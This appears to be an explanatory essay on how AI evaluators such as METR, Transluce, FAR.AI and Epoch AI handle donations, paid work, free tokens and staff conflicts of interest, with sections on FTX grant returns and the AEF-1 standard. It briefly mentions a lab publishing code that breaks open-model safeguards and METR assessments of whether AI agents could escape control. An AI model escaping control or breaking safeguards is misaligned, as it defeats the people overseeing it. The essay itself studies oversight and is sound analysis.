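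The lab has found a way to break the safeguards of models that anybody can download, and it publishes its code. Sceptics can run the code themselves, so perhaps the lab loses only 5 per cent of its trust by taking the gift. The value of its work rises to 1.4 × 0.95 = 1.33 times what it was, so it should accept. An evaluator can therefore be right to refuse a gift that the lab should take. But although sceptics can check that the lab's attack works, they can't tell from running the code whether the lab neglected some other topic to please the donor.

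The loss of trust is often uncertain. A gift with a 10 per cent chance of causing a scandal that destroys 80 per cent of an organisation's trust has an expected *y* of 8 per cent, which a 40 per cent rise in output easily outweighs. But I would not expect a sensible board to be comfortable with this calculation, because an organisation that had lost 80 per cent of its credibility might well close.

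The model leaves out a good deal:

- Nobody has measured *y* for any AI evaluator, so a board can get whatever answer it likes by guessing.
- Trust does not always fall smoothly. A regulator might decide to accept no reports at all from evaluators that take developers' money.
- The model assumes that the results are as accurate with the gift as without it. It therefore covers the appearance of bias and ignores bias itself.
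- A scandal at one evaluator makes people doubt the others. A board that considers only its own organisation will accept too many gifts.
- The money may last a year or two, while a damaged reputation can take much longer to repair.

*x* is also easy to get wrong. It should be the rise in output compared with what the organisation could do on its next best source of money, which may be much less than the rise compared with having nothing. The formula does not account for complicity, and a board that believes the money is stolen should not use it.

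### Vetting a donor

A nonprofit has to find out who a donor is and what they want before it can apply any of these arguments. PauseAI UK has published an unusually detailed procedure for this, because many of its potential donors will give only if the public doesn't learn their names. Some work for AI companies and fear retaliation from their employers. Others support political candidates and worry that AI companies' campaign groups would target those candidates.

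By accepting a gift, PauseAI UK could become a front for somebody else's interests. Miller suggests that an investor betting against AI companies might fund a campaign to lower their share prices, while an investor who owns the shares might fund much the same campaign, believing that talk of dangerous capabilities raises them. He considered keeping donors anonymous even to the group, so that they could not influence it, but no outsider could verify that the staff didn't know who the donors were. The group also has to avoid taking money from people under sanctions.

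Anybody who gives more than £1,000 therefore has to provide a name, an email address and a country of residence. PauseAI UK checks whether the donor is under sanctions, holds a prominent political position or is publicly notorious. This lower threshold exists mainly to catch people who split a large gift into small ones. Above £10,000, it also asks:

- the donor's nationality, and the name on the account that the payment will come from;
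- how the donor came by the money;
- whether the donor is acting for, or receiving funds from, a third party or a foreign power;
- whether the donor will still be solvent after making the gift;
- whether the donor has major financial interests related to AI, not counting broad holdings such as index funds.

The board then decides whether to accept. A large stake in AI does not usually rule a donor out, but the board has to make sure the gift is unrestricted. PauseAI UK will return the gift if the donor tries to influence its strategy. The same checks apply to professional advisers who recommend gifts to wealthy clients, since an adviser with many clients can have as much influence as a donor.

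Miller admits that the procedure has drawbacks. Keeping donors secret makes a pause look like an extreme idea that people are ashamed to support, when PauseAI UK wants to show that it is common sense. The group also can't say who has refused to fund it, because there are so few potential donors that outsiders could identify the actual donors by elimination. Miller would prefer to publish every donation.

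A more basic weakness is that most of the answers come from the donors themselves. The board's four members are all long-standing PauseAI supporters, and three of them have never been paid for their PauseAI work. That makes them good judges of whether a gift would divert the campaign from its goals, which is what its members care about. An evaluator, whose readers include people who don't share its outlook, would want at least one outsider making the decision.

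The Chartered Institute of Fundraising's *Creating a Donations Acceptance and Refusal Policy*, a guide for British charities, recommends flagging an unsolicited gift from a new donor on the day it arrives, asking what the donor hopes to get in return, and looking for good news about the donor as well as bad. At some charities, an ethics committee of fundraisers, lawyers and other staff decides whether to accept a gift.

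### The legal duties of trustees

The people who run a charity may not refuse money simply because they dislike its source. The clearest official text on this is from the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. Its guidance does not cover American charities, but their directors have a broadly similar duty under state law to put the charity's purposes before their own preferences.

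The Charity Commission's *New guidance for charities facing decisions about donations* (2024) advises trustees, the board members of a British charity, to start from the position of accepting a gift. In a hard case, they should consider how likely and how serious the risks are, both of refusing, such as lost income and fewer services, and of accepting, such as losing other supporters. They should also ask how each choice fits the charity's purposes and whether they can reduce the risks, perhaps by renegotiating the donor's conditions or preparing a public explanation. The Commission warns them not to let personal views, or outside pressure unrelated to the charity's purposes, lead them to act against the charity's interests.

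Trustees must refuse money from illegal sources and gifts from people who lacked the mental capacity to decide, according to *New guidance on when trustees should accept, refuse, or return*, a summary by the law firm Hay & Kilner. They will probably also have to refuse a gift whose conditions could undermine the charity's independence.

The fundraising industry's code is stricter than the Commission. The Chartered Institute of Fundraising quotes the code's rule that charities must not refuse or return donations except in exceptional circumstances, and must record their reasons when they do. The institute supports refusal only when accepting the donation would be unlawful or would harm the charity's purposes more than the money would help them.

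Under these rules, some arguments for refusing a gift are stronger than others. An evaluator set up to provide credible, independent scrutiny can quite easily show that a developer's gift would damage its purpose by making regulators discount its reports. A trustee's distaste for AI companies is not enough on its own. Concerns about complicity and respectability count only if they affect the charity's purposes, for example by driving away its supporters.

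In practice, trustees have a lot of discretion. The Commission says it will not generally get involved unless they cannot show sound judgement and a considered process. According to Civil Society's *‘Your starting point is to accept donations,’ Commission tells charities* (2024), they should be able to show that they acted within their powers, considered the relevant factors, ignored the irrelevant ones and reached a reasonable decision. A short written record made at the time would be enough to show most of this.

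Giving money back is harder than refusing it. Once a charity has accepted a gift, the money is a charitable asset, which the charity can generally spend only on its purposes. The main exceptions are a legal obligation to return the gift and a moral obligation, which English charity law interprets narrowly. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons criticise the Commission's guidance for not fully reflecting the difference between returning a gift and refusing one.

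### Returning money: the FTX grants

AI safety groups faced this question in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the field's largest donors and was later convicted of fraud. FTX and its affiliates had made more than 1,200 charitable donations, according to Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report*, a summary of a court-appointed examiner's findings.

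The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems act as their designers intend, received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC said that the money morally, if not legally, belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It set the money aside until it could work out how to return it responsibly, and by 2024 it had paid the money to the bankruptcy estate, less legal and administrative expenses. ARC called its case particularly straightforward, because it had not spent most of the grant and other supporters were happy to cover the shortfall.

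Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, was in a much worse position. It had received around $4 million and had spent almost all of it by the time FTX collapsed. It offered FTX's estate a settlement worth a large part of its remaining assets, and the estate rejected the offer without making a counteroffer. Lightcone also asked its two biggest funders for money to repay FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) declined, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it barely enough to keep operating.

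The legal basis for such claims is a provision in Title 11 (Bankruptcy) of the U.S. Code. It allows the trustee of a bankrupt company to cancel payments that the company made in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy and recover the money (a "clawback"). The trustee can do this if the company meant to cheat its creditors or, without proof of such intent, if the company received less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return and was insolvent at the time or became insolvent as a result.

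A claim of that kind is easy to make against a gift, since donors don't normally receive equal value in return. The law protects some charitable gifts, typically those of up to 15 per cent of the donor's income for the year, but only if the donor was a "natural person" (a human being) rather than a company or foundation. This is one reason for a charity to ask, as PauseAI UK does, whether a donor will remain solvent.

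A recipient who acted in good faith can keep a gift to the extent that it gave the donor value in return. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, made a moral version of this argument in *IMPCO, don't injure yourself by returning FTXFF money*, where he argued that people who had done the work FTX paid for had earned the money and owed nothing back. This is persuasive for a researcher who has already spent a year's grant on rent. It looks weaker as a legal defence, because the statute defines value as property or the settling of a debt, and research for the benefit of humanity doesn't give FTX property or settle its debts.

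Keeping unspent money is harder to defend on either ground. Aceso Under Glass' *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* concludes that its author could not retroactively earn the $6,000 she still had from an FTX grant, because it came from theft. She thought she should return it to the victims or give it away.

Many larger recipients returned their FTX money. Effective Ventures, then the parent of several effective altruism charities, repaid $26.8 million, all it had received from FTX in 2022, according to its *EV updates*. Fortune (2023) reported that Stanford University had promised to return all of its FTX gifts, which totaled about $5.5 million according to a lawsuit. By the time of the examiner's report in 2024, the FTX estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. Its lawyers decided that the smallest gifts were not worth pursuing.

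In early 2022, a few months after Tofel stepped down as its president, ProPublica (2022) announced a $5 million grant from a Bankman-Fried family foundation for reporting on pandemics. That December it decided to return the $1.6 million it had received, according to PYMNTS's *Nonprofit Newsroom ProPublica to Return Grant From Bankman-Fried Foundation*. A newsroom that doesn't judge donors when they give may still have to judge them later, after it has hired reporters.

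The moral case for returning the money became less clear as the bankruptcy went on. ARC had said that it might reconsider if customers and creditors were unexpectedly repaid in full. In May 2024, Fortune's *FTX customers will get their money back and more* reported that the vast majority of customers were likely to receive 118 per cent of their claims. The biggest winners were hedge funds and other investors who had bought claims cheaply from customers after the collapse. A charity that returned a grant out of sympathy for the victims may have been helping those investors instead, although nobody could have known that in 2022.

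The estate's deadline for suing grantees in the US passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, except where it had already filed a complaint or the grantee had agreed to an extension. Effective Ventures has since tightened its checks on donors. Better questions would probably not have exposed Bankman-Fried, who could have said that he was solvent and had earned his money from a successful business. Cash reserves and a second funder would have helped most grantees more, since these allowed ARC to return the money.

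## What AI safety organisations' funding policies allow and forbid

A board that decides who may fund it only after a donation is offered has a strong incentive to accept. If it writes its rules in advance, staff can decline a gift without insulting the donor, and outsiders can check whether the organisation follows its rules. AI safety groups have chosen quite different rules.

METR refuses money from AI developers and their employees, though it uses developers' models free of charge. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, permits money from both and relies mainly on disclosure. Epoch AI, FAR.AI and SecureBio do paid work for developers, under different conditions. In the table, a dash means the organisation's main statement on funding or paid work sets no rule on the subject, although the organisation may have one elsewhere.

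| | METR | Transluce | Epoch AI | FAR.AI | SecureBio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company donations | Refuses | Allows; none in 2025 | Lists paid work only | Allows, within a 10% cap on developers' money | – |
| Payment for evaluations | Refuses | Allows; none so far | Allows | Allows, within the same cap | Sometimes asks for costs |
| Employee donations | Refuses | Allows; 38% of 2025 revenue | – | – | – |
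| Free computing or model access | Accepts, including for its own research and engineering | Accepts | – | – | Asks for access to the models it tests |
| The organisation's own shareholdings | – | None in AI developers | Holds AI and chip stocks | – | – |
| Disclosure | Names donors without amounts; reports remaining conflicts with each assessment | Yearly share of revenue; funding ties with each evaluation | Donors of $70,000 or more; most paid work | Share of revenue from consulting for developers | Funding, or its absence, in every public report |

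The table shows no rule on employee donations for Epoch AI, FAR.AI or SecureBio. In March 2026 the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from developers' staff, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* A group without a policy may never have taken such a gift, but it will have to make a rule when somebody offers a gift, and the sums on offer are growing. In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, months before it listed on the stock market.

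### METR's change of rule

Between 2025 and late 2026, METR went from accepting limited donations from AI developers' employees to refusing them all. In 2025 it was open to gifts from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, provided that such gifts made up less than half of its funding. That limit was generous, because few organisations can lose almost half their income without laying people off.

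By March 2026 METR was describing the limits differently, telling Transformer that it took no money from AI companies, their executives or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". The last group could include a mid-level safety researcher who was METR's main contact at a developer, because METR would find it awkward to criticise a donor's work. METR added that its restrictions had generally been much tighter in practice, and that it had turned down donations to protect its "actual and perceived impartiality".

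Later that year the ban became complete. METR says in *Why donate?* that it cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The general reason it gives is that a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations independent and trustworthy. By then METR had published a pilot assessment of whether AI agents could escape control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, whose employees the ban covers.

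The growing wealth of those people may have influenced the timing of METR's decision, though this is a guess. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy in early 2026, pointed out that its employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might review the company. The rewritten policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. A limit on employee donations hardly matters when the sums are modest, but it becomes hard to manage once a few employees could each pay for a whole evaluator.

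A complete ban is also easier to run. Under the earlier rules, METR could have accepted a gift from a junior engineer who was later promoted to a job controlling what METR was allowed to see. It would then have had to return the money or keep a financial tie to that person. Google matches employees' donations, so a permitted gift from one of its engineers could also have brought in company money, which METR does not take.

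### Transluce's policy, clause by clause

Transluce made the opposite choice. In 2025, 6 per cent of its revenue came from the personal wealth of OpenAI employees and 32 per cent from that of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing from the companies themselves. The total of 38 per cent would have been within METR's old limit of half, but under METR's present rule Transluce would have had to find more than a third of its revenue elsewhere.

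Transluce wrote the policy to be consistent with AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that requires evaluators to publish a conflict of interest policy. The policy's opening clause bars funding that would forbid an area of research or give the funder editorial control, meaning a say over what Transluce studies, concludes or publishes. A donor could still fund only the subjects it likes, because a grant for one subject does not forbid work on the others.

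The second clause permits funding from developers and their employees "with limitations", but the limitations Transluce lists are all duties to disclose. The policy sets no cap on the amount and, unlike METR's earlier rules, does not exclude money from executives. Each fiscal year, Transluce must publish the share of its revenue that comes from developers and their employees. It must also disclose when a developer has paid for an evaluation and require the developer to do the same, even when the developer is using the evaluation to satisfy a regulator. Requiring disclosure from the developer is useful because many people will see an outside evaluation only in the developer's own documents. By November 2026, Transluce had not carried out any paid evaluations.

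The percentages don't show how many people gave. If forty engineers supplied the 32 per cent from Anthropic staff, Transluce could annoy any one of them without risking much of its funding, but it would be much more careful around a single co-founder who gave the whole amount. The figures are also annual, so readers of the November 2026 version cannot see how much employees gave in the year Anthropic went public.

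For evaluations meant to inform the public, the third clause sets rules for staff with conflicts of interest and requires Transluce to disclose relevant funding alongside its results, including money from the developer's immediate competitors and their employees. Competitors' money is relevant because a reader who knows about Transluce's Anthropic funding may want to scrutinise a harsh report on OpenAI as well as a favourable one on Anthropic. But because Transluce has donors at both companies, it will have to attach much the same disclosure to nearly every evaluation of a leading American model, and readers may stop noticing it.

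The fourth clause forbids Transluce from owning shares in AI developers, or any other asset directly tied to their value. It makes no exception for donated shares, so Transluce would presumably have to sell them at once.

In the last clause of its policy, Transluce counts an organisation as an AI developer if substantially the same people govern that organisation and a developer, and gives the OpenAI Foundation as an example. It defines "funding" as monetary donations or revenue, which excludes computing credits. Transluce may accept credits under the second clause and discloses them in the research that uses them, but they do not count towards the annual percentages. Read literally, the ban on funding that brings editorial control doesn't cover credits either, which is probably an oversight. Transluce also defines "direct equity" to exclude index funds but then never uses the term, so it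 is unclear whether a large index-fund holding could count as a staff member's "significant financial interest".

### Conditions on paid work

Epoch AI accepts payment from AI developers for projects. Before agreeing to work with any partner, it asks questions such as whether the partner makes important decisions about AI, whether the results will be public and whether Epoch will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. Its standing policy also includes the disclosure promises it made after the FrontierMath affair.

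Epoch's list of paid work gives the client, year and project, but not the price, and Epoch may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000. The list therefore shows that OpenAI was a client in 2026, but not what share of Epoch's income came from OpenAI. Transluce's policy, by contrast, gives the share but doesn't name donors. Either organisation could publish the missing information without much trouble, although some individual donors would object to being named.

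FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* caps revenue from for-profit AI developers, and from charities acting on their behalf, at 10 per cent of FAR.AI's total for the year. The cap does not cover gifts from developers' employees, so FAR.AI could have received the same 38 per cent as Transluce without breaking its rule.

FAR.AI also accepts some secrecy. It may sign non-disclosure agreements and give the client ownership of the work, and it acknowledges that it often cannot comment publicly on tests of unreleased models. It will not sign anything that would stop it from commenting freely on models that are already public, and it has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish what it learned. It may withhold a finding for safety reasons, such as a weakness the developer has not yet fixed, but not to protect a company from competitive harm. These limits are sensible, but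 FAR.AI could still find a serious problem before a model's release and be unable to tell the public until afterwards.

SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and does other assessments for free. It never accepts funding that depends on the results, and it states in every public report whether it received funding.

These organisations also disagree about what to charge. Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, and FAR.AI charges developers market rates where practical, because a charity that works cheaply for a rich company is subsidising it with donors' money. But profitable work gives the charity a reason to want the client back. An evaluator that only recovers its costs has less to lose when a client leaves, though it may still need the income to keep its staff. METR avoids this problem by charging nothing, so its donors pay for the staff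 who assess some of the world's most valuable companies.

### Free models and computing

Developers usually charge for their models by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. An organisation given free tokens is therefore receiving the company's main product. METR describes its free supply only as "significant".

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that taking tokens undermines METR's refusal of cash. Gyges estimates that METR's tokens would sell for many millions of dollars, but adds that METR would never sell them. Gyges concludes that refusing cash while taking tokens may be ethically reasonable, but does not make METR independent.

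The objection is stronger when METR's engineers use a free model to write ordinary software than when METR tests a developer's unreleased model. METR would need the developer's permission for such a test even if it paid full price, so free tokens save it money but add little to the power the developer already has. For ordinary software, METR could use a rival's model or pay for the tokens, so the gift covers an expense that METR would otherwise pay from its own budget, just as cash would.

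Suppose an evaluator refuses $50,000 from an OpenAI engineer but uses $2 million worth of free tokens from OpenAI. If the worry is that the evaluator will hesitate to offend its supporters, the tokens are a bigger problem than the donation would have been. Refusing the donation still has some value, because a personal gift can make the evaluator feel obliged to a particular person in a way that a company-wide access scheme does not. But the evaluator would mislead people if it described itself as free of developers' support.

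Leaving free tokens out of the accounts can also make published percentages understate the share of resources that comes from developers and their staff. A nonprofit with revenue of $10 million, of which $1 million comes from developers' employees, would report a share of 10 per cent. If it also used $2 million worth of free tokens, developers and their staff would be supplying $3 million of its $12 million in total resources, or 25 per cent. That estimate is probably too high, because the nonprofit would have bought fewer tokens at full price. Even so, a rough figure with the method explained would be more informative than the word "significant".

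Support in kind can go beyond tokens. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic supplied a visiting METR team with company equipment and workspace that October. Outsiders need some support of this kind to examine a company from the inside, and it is a small benefit compared with free use of a frontier model.

### Cases that test the wording

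If an Anthropic engineer resigned on Friday and gave an evaluator $1 million of her shares on Monday, she would no longer be an employee under some funding policies. Transluce would not have to count such a gift in its annual percentage, because it defines a "developer employee" as somebody who works for a developer when they contribute. METR's ban covers "employees", so on an ordinary reading it would not apply to her either. She would still gain when Anthropic does well if she had kept other shares, yet METR would refuse a gift from a colleague who had sold all his shares but kept his job.

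Rules based on jobs are easier to check than rules based on wealth, and they cover the people who may have power over an evaluator's access. To cover shareholders too, an evaluator would have to ask large donors about their investments, as PauseAI UK does. A simpler remedy would be to keep treating people as employees for a year or two after they leave.

Suppose the engineer keeps her job and her husband, a doctor, makes the gift from their joint account. Whether METR's ban applies depends on which of them decided to give, and METR has no way of knowing that. Transluce would not count the gift, because the husband does not work for a developer. For its own staff, however, Transluce treats a couple's money as shared, and employees may not evaluate a developer's systems if their spouse has a significant financial interest in that developer.

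Marriage can also create a conflict of interest without a donation. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. A funding policy cannot deal with a tie like this, however strictly it limits donations.

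Donor-advised funds are hard to classify under these policies because the account's owner is not the legal donor. METR's phrase "at the direction of" seems to cover a developer's employee who recommends a grant, even if she put the money into the account before joining the developer. Transluce's definition depends on whether recommending a grant counts as contributing, which its policy does not specify. Enforcement is even harder. METR recommends that supporters give through Every.org, a website that passes donations on in unrestricted batches, and a donor's name does not reveal their employer, so the ban must depend a good deal on donors' honesty.

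The policies also differ on foundations linked to a developer. Transluce would count money from the OpenAI Foundation as a developer's. FAR.AI's cap would apply only if the foundation was "acting on behalf of" OpenAI, and the foundation could reply that it controls the company and does not act for it. Transluce's test is clearer, but it also has a gap. If an Anthropic co-founder set up a foundation with an independent board, Transluce's wording would let it leave the foundation's grants out of the percentage, because different people would govern the company and the foundation, and the foundation would not be an employee. METR would have to refuse the grants if the co-founder chose the recipients.

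Pooled funds are harder to judge because donors give up the choice of recipient. If a developer's employee donates to a fund whose managers then decide to support METR, METR's wording does not forbid it from accepting. METR already takes money from the pooled funds of Longview Philanthropy, which Transformer expects to benefit from Anthropic employees' giving. Bak-Coleman doubts that putting a charity between a company and its evaluator cuts off meaningful influence. It cuts off some, since the employee cannot reward or punish METR directly, but the fund's managers still know who their largest donors are and would like them to give again.

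Gyges describes a longer chain, in which Coefficient Giving funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and the programme recently gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would end up, but concedes that there is no proof. The grant does not break METR's rule, because Coefficient Giving is not an AI developer. But METR's list of supporters does not name Coefficient Giving, so the two look less connected than they are.

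### What caps, bans and disclosure can do

A percentage cap protects an organisation from depending on developers as a group. If it receives *D* from them and *N* from everybody else, a cap of *c* means that *D* / (*D* + *N*) can be at most *c*, which works out as

*D* ≤ *cN* / (1 − *c*).

FAR.AI's rule allows at most 10 per cent of revenue to come from AI developers. A lab that follows this rule could lose all its developer clients at once and still keep at least 90 per cent of its revenue, so it can risk offending them.

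A cap that limits developer money to 10 per cent of a lab's revenue becomes tighter when other funding falls. A lab with $9 million from other sources may take $1 million from developers. If a foundation withdraws and the $9 million falls to $4.5 million, the limit falls to $500,000, and the lab has to turn away paying clients during a budget crisis. Its board will be tempted to suspend the rule. A cap on the whole organisation can also hide a team's dependence on developers, since 10 per cent of the lab's revenue might be the entire budget of the group that tests one company's models. The cap does little for appearances either, because a critic can truthfully say that the lab takes OpenAI's money without mentioning how much.

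A ban deals with appearances better because anyone can understand it. It also prevents gifts from growing gradually, with each seeming only slightly larger than the last. But the organisation loses the work that the refused money would have paid for, and it relies more on its remaining funders, of whom there may be only one. Redwood Research, for example, runs on a grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan. A rule about AI developers would not make such a group less dependent on its main funder.

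Disclosure is the least demanding policy, but it doesn't remove the funder's influence. An evaluator that gets 38 per cent of its revenue from developers' employees has the same reasons to please them after it publishes the figure. Disclosure does let readers take the tie into account and journalists ask about it, and the evaluator can't be caught hiding it. But readers don't know how much to allow for the tie, because nobody has measured how much such gifts affect evaluations. They could make a better guess if evaluators published the largest single gift from a developer's employee, the number of such donors and the estimated value of any free computing. Evaluators could publish all three without naming anybody.

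## Checking a single evaluation for conflicts of interest

A funding policy applies to a whole organisation, but the people who carry out an evaluation can have conflicts of interest through their own shares, former employers or spouses. An organisation that accepts no money from AI developers can still send someone to assess a company where she hopes to work next year. Organisations therefore need to check each evaluation for conflicts separately, ideally before the work begins.

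### How the check works

Everyone who will work on the evaluation first declares their ties to the developer and its competitors, including shares, jobs, consulting, close relationships and talks about future employment. The form should specify how far back to go, because people can honestly disagree about when an old job stops mattering. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) cites the rule at the journal *PNAS*, which counts interests from the 48 months before submission.

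The organisation then decides which ties matter. METR uses the reasonable-outsider test that Bak-Coleman applied to the forum's members. Staff write down what each person working on a risk assessment contributed and the full details of any potential conflicts. They ask whether publishing all of it would materially reduce the trust of "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR".

It is sensible to list what each person contributed to the evaluation. Suppose a researcher's brother works at OpenAI. Few readers would mind if the researcher only drew the charts for a report on OpenAI, but many would if he alone decided whether the company's safeguards were adequate.

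The test's main weakness is that METR applies it itself. People who spend their days among AI developers' staff may see nothing odd in ties that would surprise an outsider. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. Gyges thinks this disclosure understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges argues that by that standard METR would probably have to stop assessing Anthropic. METR could easily make its test more convincing by asking a few outsiders to apply it.

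Once the organisation has found a tie that matters, it can keep the person out of the evaluation entirely (recusal) or limit what they do. When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write medical guidelines, a panel member with a relevant tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. The organisation could similarly let a former OpenAI engineer explain how the company's systems work and leave the conclusions to her colleagues. It could also have somebody without the tie supervise her work. Supervision is useful when she is the only person who understands the subject, although a supervisor may not notice a question she never raised.

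Finally, the published report discloses the ties that remain. Readers need to know what each tie is, what the person who has it did on the evaluation and what the evaluator did about it, but they rarely need the person's name.

### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published on 4 December 2025, is the closest thing the field has to a common set of rules. It sets minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations and includes a checklist. Evaluators wrote it for their own use, and Transluce, one of the first to use it, founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

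An evaluation meets the AEF-1 standard only if the "system provider", meaning the developer of the AI system under test, "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The standard evidently does not ban payment itself, because Transluce wrote its own policy to be consistent with AEF-1 and permits paid evaluations. A fee would presumably break the control clause only if it gave the developer real power over the evaluator.

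Another clause requires the evaluator to disclose clearly any potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. More specifically, the evaluator must disclose any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator. The standard also deals with direct equity held by a spouse, "spousal equivalent" or dependant. The evaluator must also say whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or its direct competitors.

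AEF-1 lists these questions under disclosure, so an evaluator that answers "yes" apparently has to tell its readers but may continue the evaluation. AEF-1 is therefore much closer to Transluce's approach to funding than to METR's.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

After Bak-Coleman first questioned the independence of the forum's members, some people involved in the project replied by pointing him to AEF-1. He published his objections to it on 3 December 2026. He complains that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages, while the conflict of interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors takes about one, and that its 39 references include almost none of the existing research on conflicts of interest. The length comparison is a little unfair, since AEF-1 covers the operating conditions of an evaluation as well as conflicts. The complaint about the references is fairer, because people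 in medicine have been writing these rules for decades.

Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps in AEF-1's checklist with an invented case. A brother and sister found an AI company, and their father invests in it. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves and starts an evaluator with money from the father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary, plus new equity. He also worries that the company will not invite him back if he is too critical. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on the checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

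**Recent employment and job offers.** The checklist question about simultaneous employment doesn't cover a job that ended last month or one that starts next month. Bak-Coleman gives three real examples. In one, an evaluator on METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR answered "No" to the question. That answer was correct but didn't reveal the conflict. METR disclosed the talks in its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them.

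His second example is a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report assessed whether AI agents inside several companies, including OpenAI, had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without human permission. Bak-Coleman found no mention of the researcher's recent employment in the report's AEF-1 checklist. This example supports his objection better than the job talks do, because former employees often still have shares in a company and friends there, and the question as written gave METR no reason to mention the old job.

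In the third example, a researcher advised OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to its GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated the same model. He was not exactly evaluating his own work, since persuasion and mental health are different subjects, but a reader would want to know about the consulting. Bak-Coleman does not say whether Transluce disclosed it elsewhere in the report.

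AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts probably covers all three cases. But people tend to answer the questions on a form, so if it asks only about present jobs, they will mostly disclose present jobs. The forum could fix this by adding a time limit like the one *PNAS* uses and a question about discussions of future jobs.

Bak-Coleman is right that the control clause, read literally, would let OpenAI control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, because the clause mentions only the developer under evaluation. The evaluator would still have to disclose any stake OpenAI held in it. A company gains when a report damages its rival, so the heart and cardiology associations treat a tie to a competing manufacturer as relevant in the same way as a tie to the manufacturer itself.

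The real case Bak-Coleman offers is weaker than the objection. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, in April 2025, and Goodfire became an embedded assessor for OpenAI in November 2026. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. An early investor often has a small stake and no say in daily decisions. If Anthropic still has its shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them, which seems about right for a small holding. A large holding with a board seat should disqualify Goodfire, but on this reading AEF-1 would not disqualify it.

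**Relatives, friends and colleagues.** The standard's provision on family shareholdings covers spouses and dependants, but the sister in Bak-Coleman's story is neither. The provision also misses family ties that don't involve shares. The husband of one investigator of the Hugging Face break-in joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. If asked only about equity, that investigator would have nothing to report unless the couple also held shares.

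It is harder to say how far the rule should extend. Parents and siblings are easy to add, but friends are difficult because the field is so small that an evaluator might have to declare a great many of them. Like the accounting standard Gyges describes, the rule could cover anyone the evaluator has lived with or had a romantic relationship with, and leave ordinary friendships to METR's test. The general statement that "some METR staff" have strong social ties would also be more informative if it specified whether any of those staff worked on the assessment.

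Evaluators want to be invited back, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with the developer's power to refuse them access next time. This is his most serious objection, because redrafting the checklist would not help, and disclosing a conflict that every such evaluator shares adds little. An evaluator that studies several developers depends less on any one of them, but only if the others don't also refuse access because of its report. Gyges similarly argues that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it.

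In the invented case, the father owns part of the company and funds the evaluator, but AEF-1's specific questions don't cover him because he is neither the developer nor a member of the evaluator's staff. In his earlier post, Bak-Coleman expected people to reply that some donors have moved their AI shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees of AI companies have sold theirs. He answered that individual cases matter less than the structure, but the details do matter when judging a single evaluation. A donor who has given away his shares has different interests from one who still holds them, and an evaluator can't tell readers which kind of donor it has unless it asks.

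The objections show that AEF-1's checklist is incomplete, though its title promises only minimum conditions. They don't show that any of the evaluations he names reached a wrong conclusion. Adding a few questions would close four of the five gaps. The fifth, the evaluator's wish to be invited back, requires a change in who controls access.

### A worked example: METR at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best case for trying this check because the access was unusually deep and the disclosures were unusually full. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

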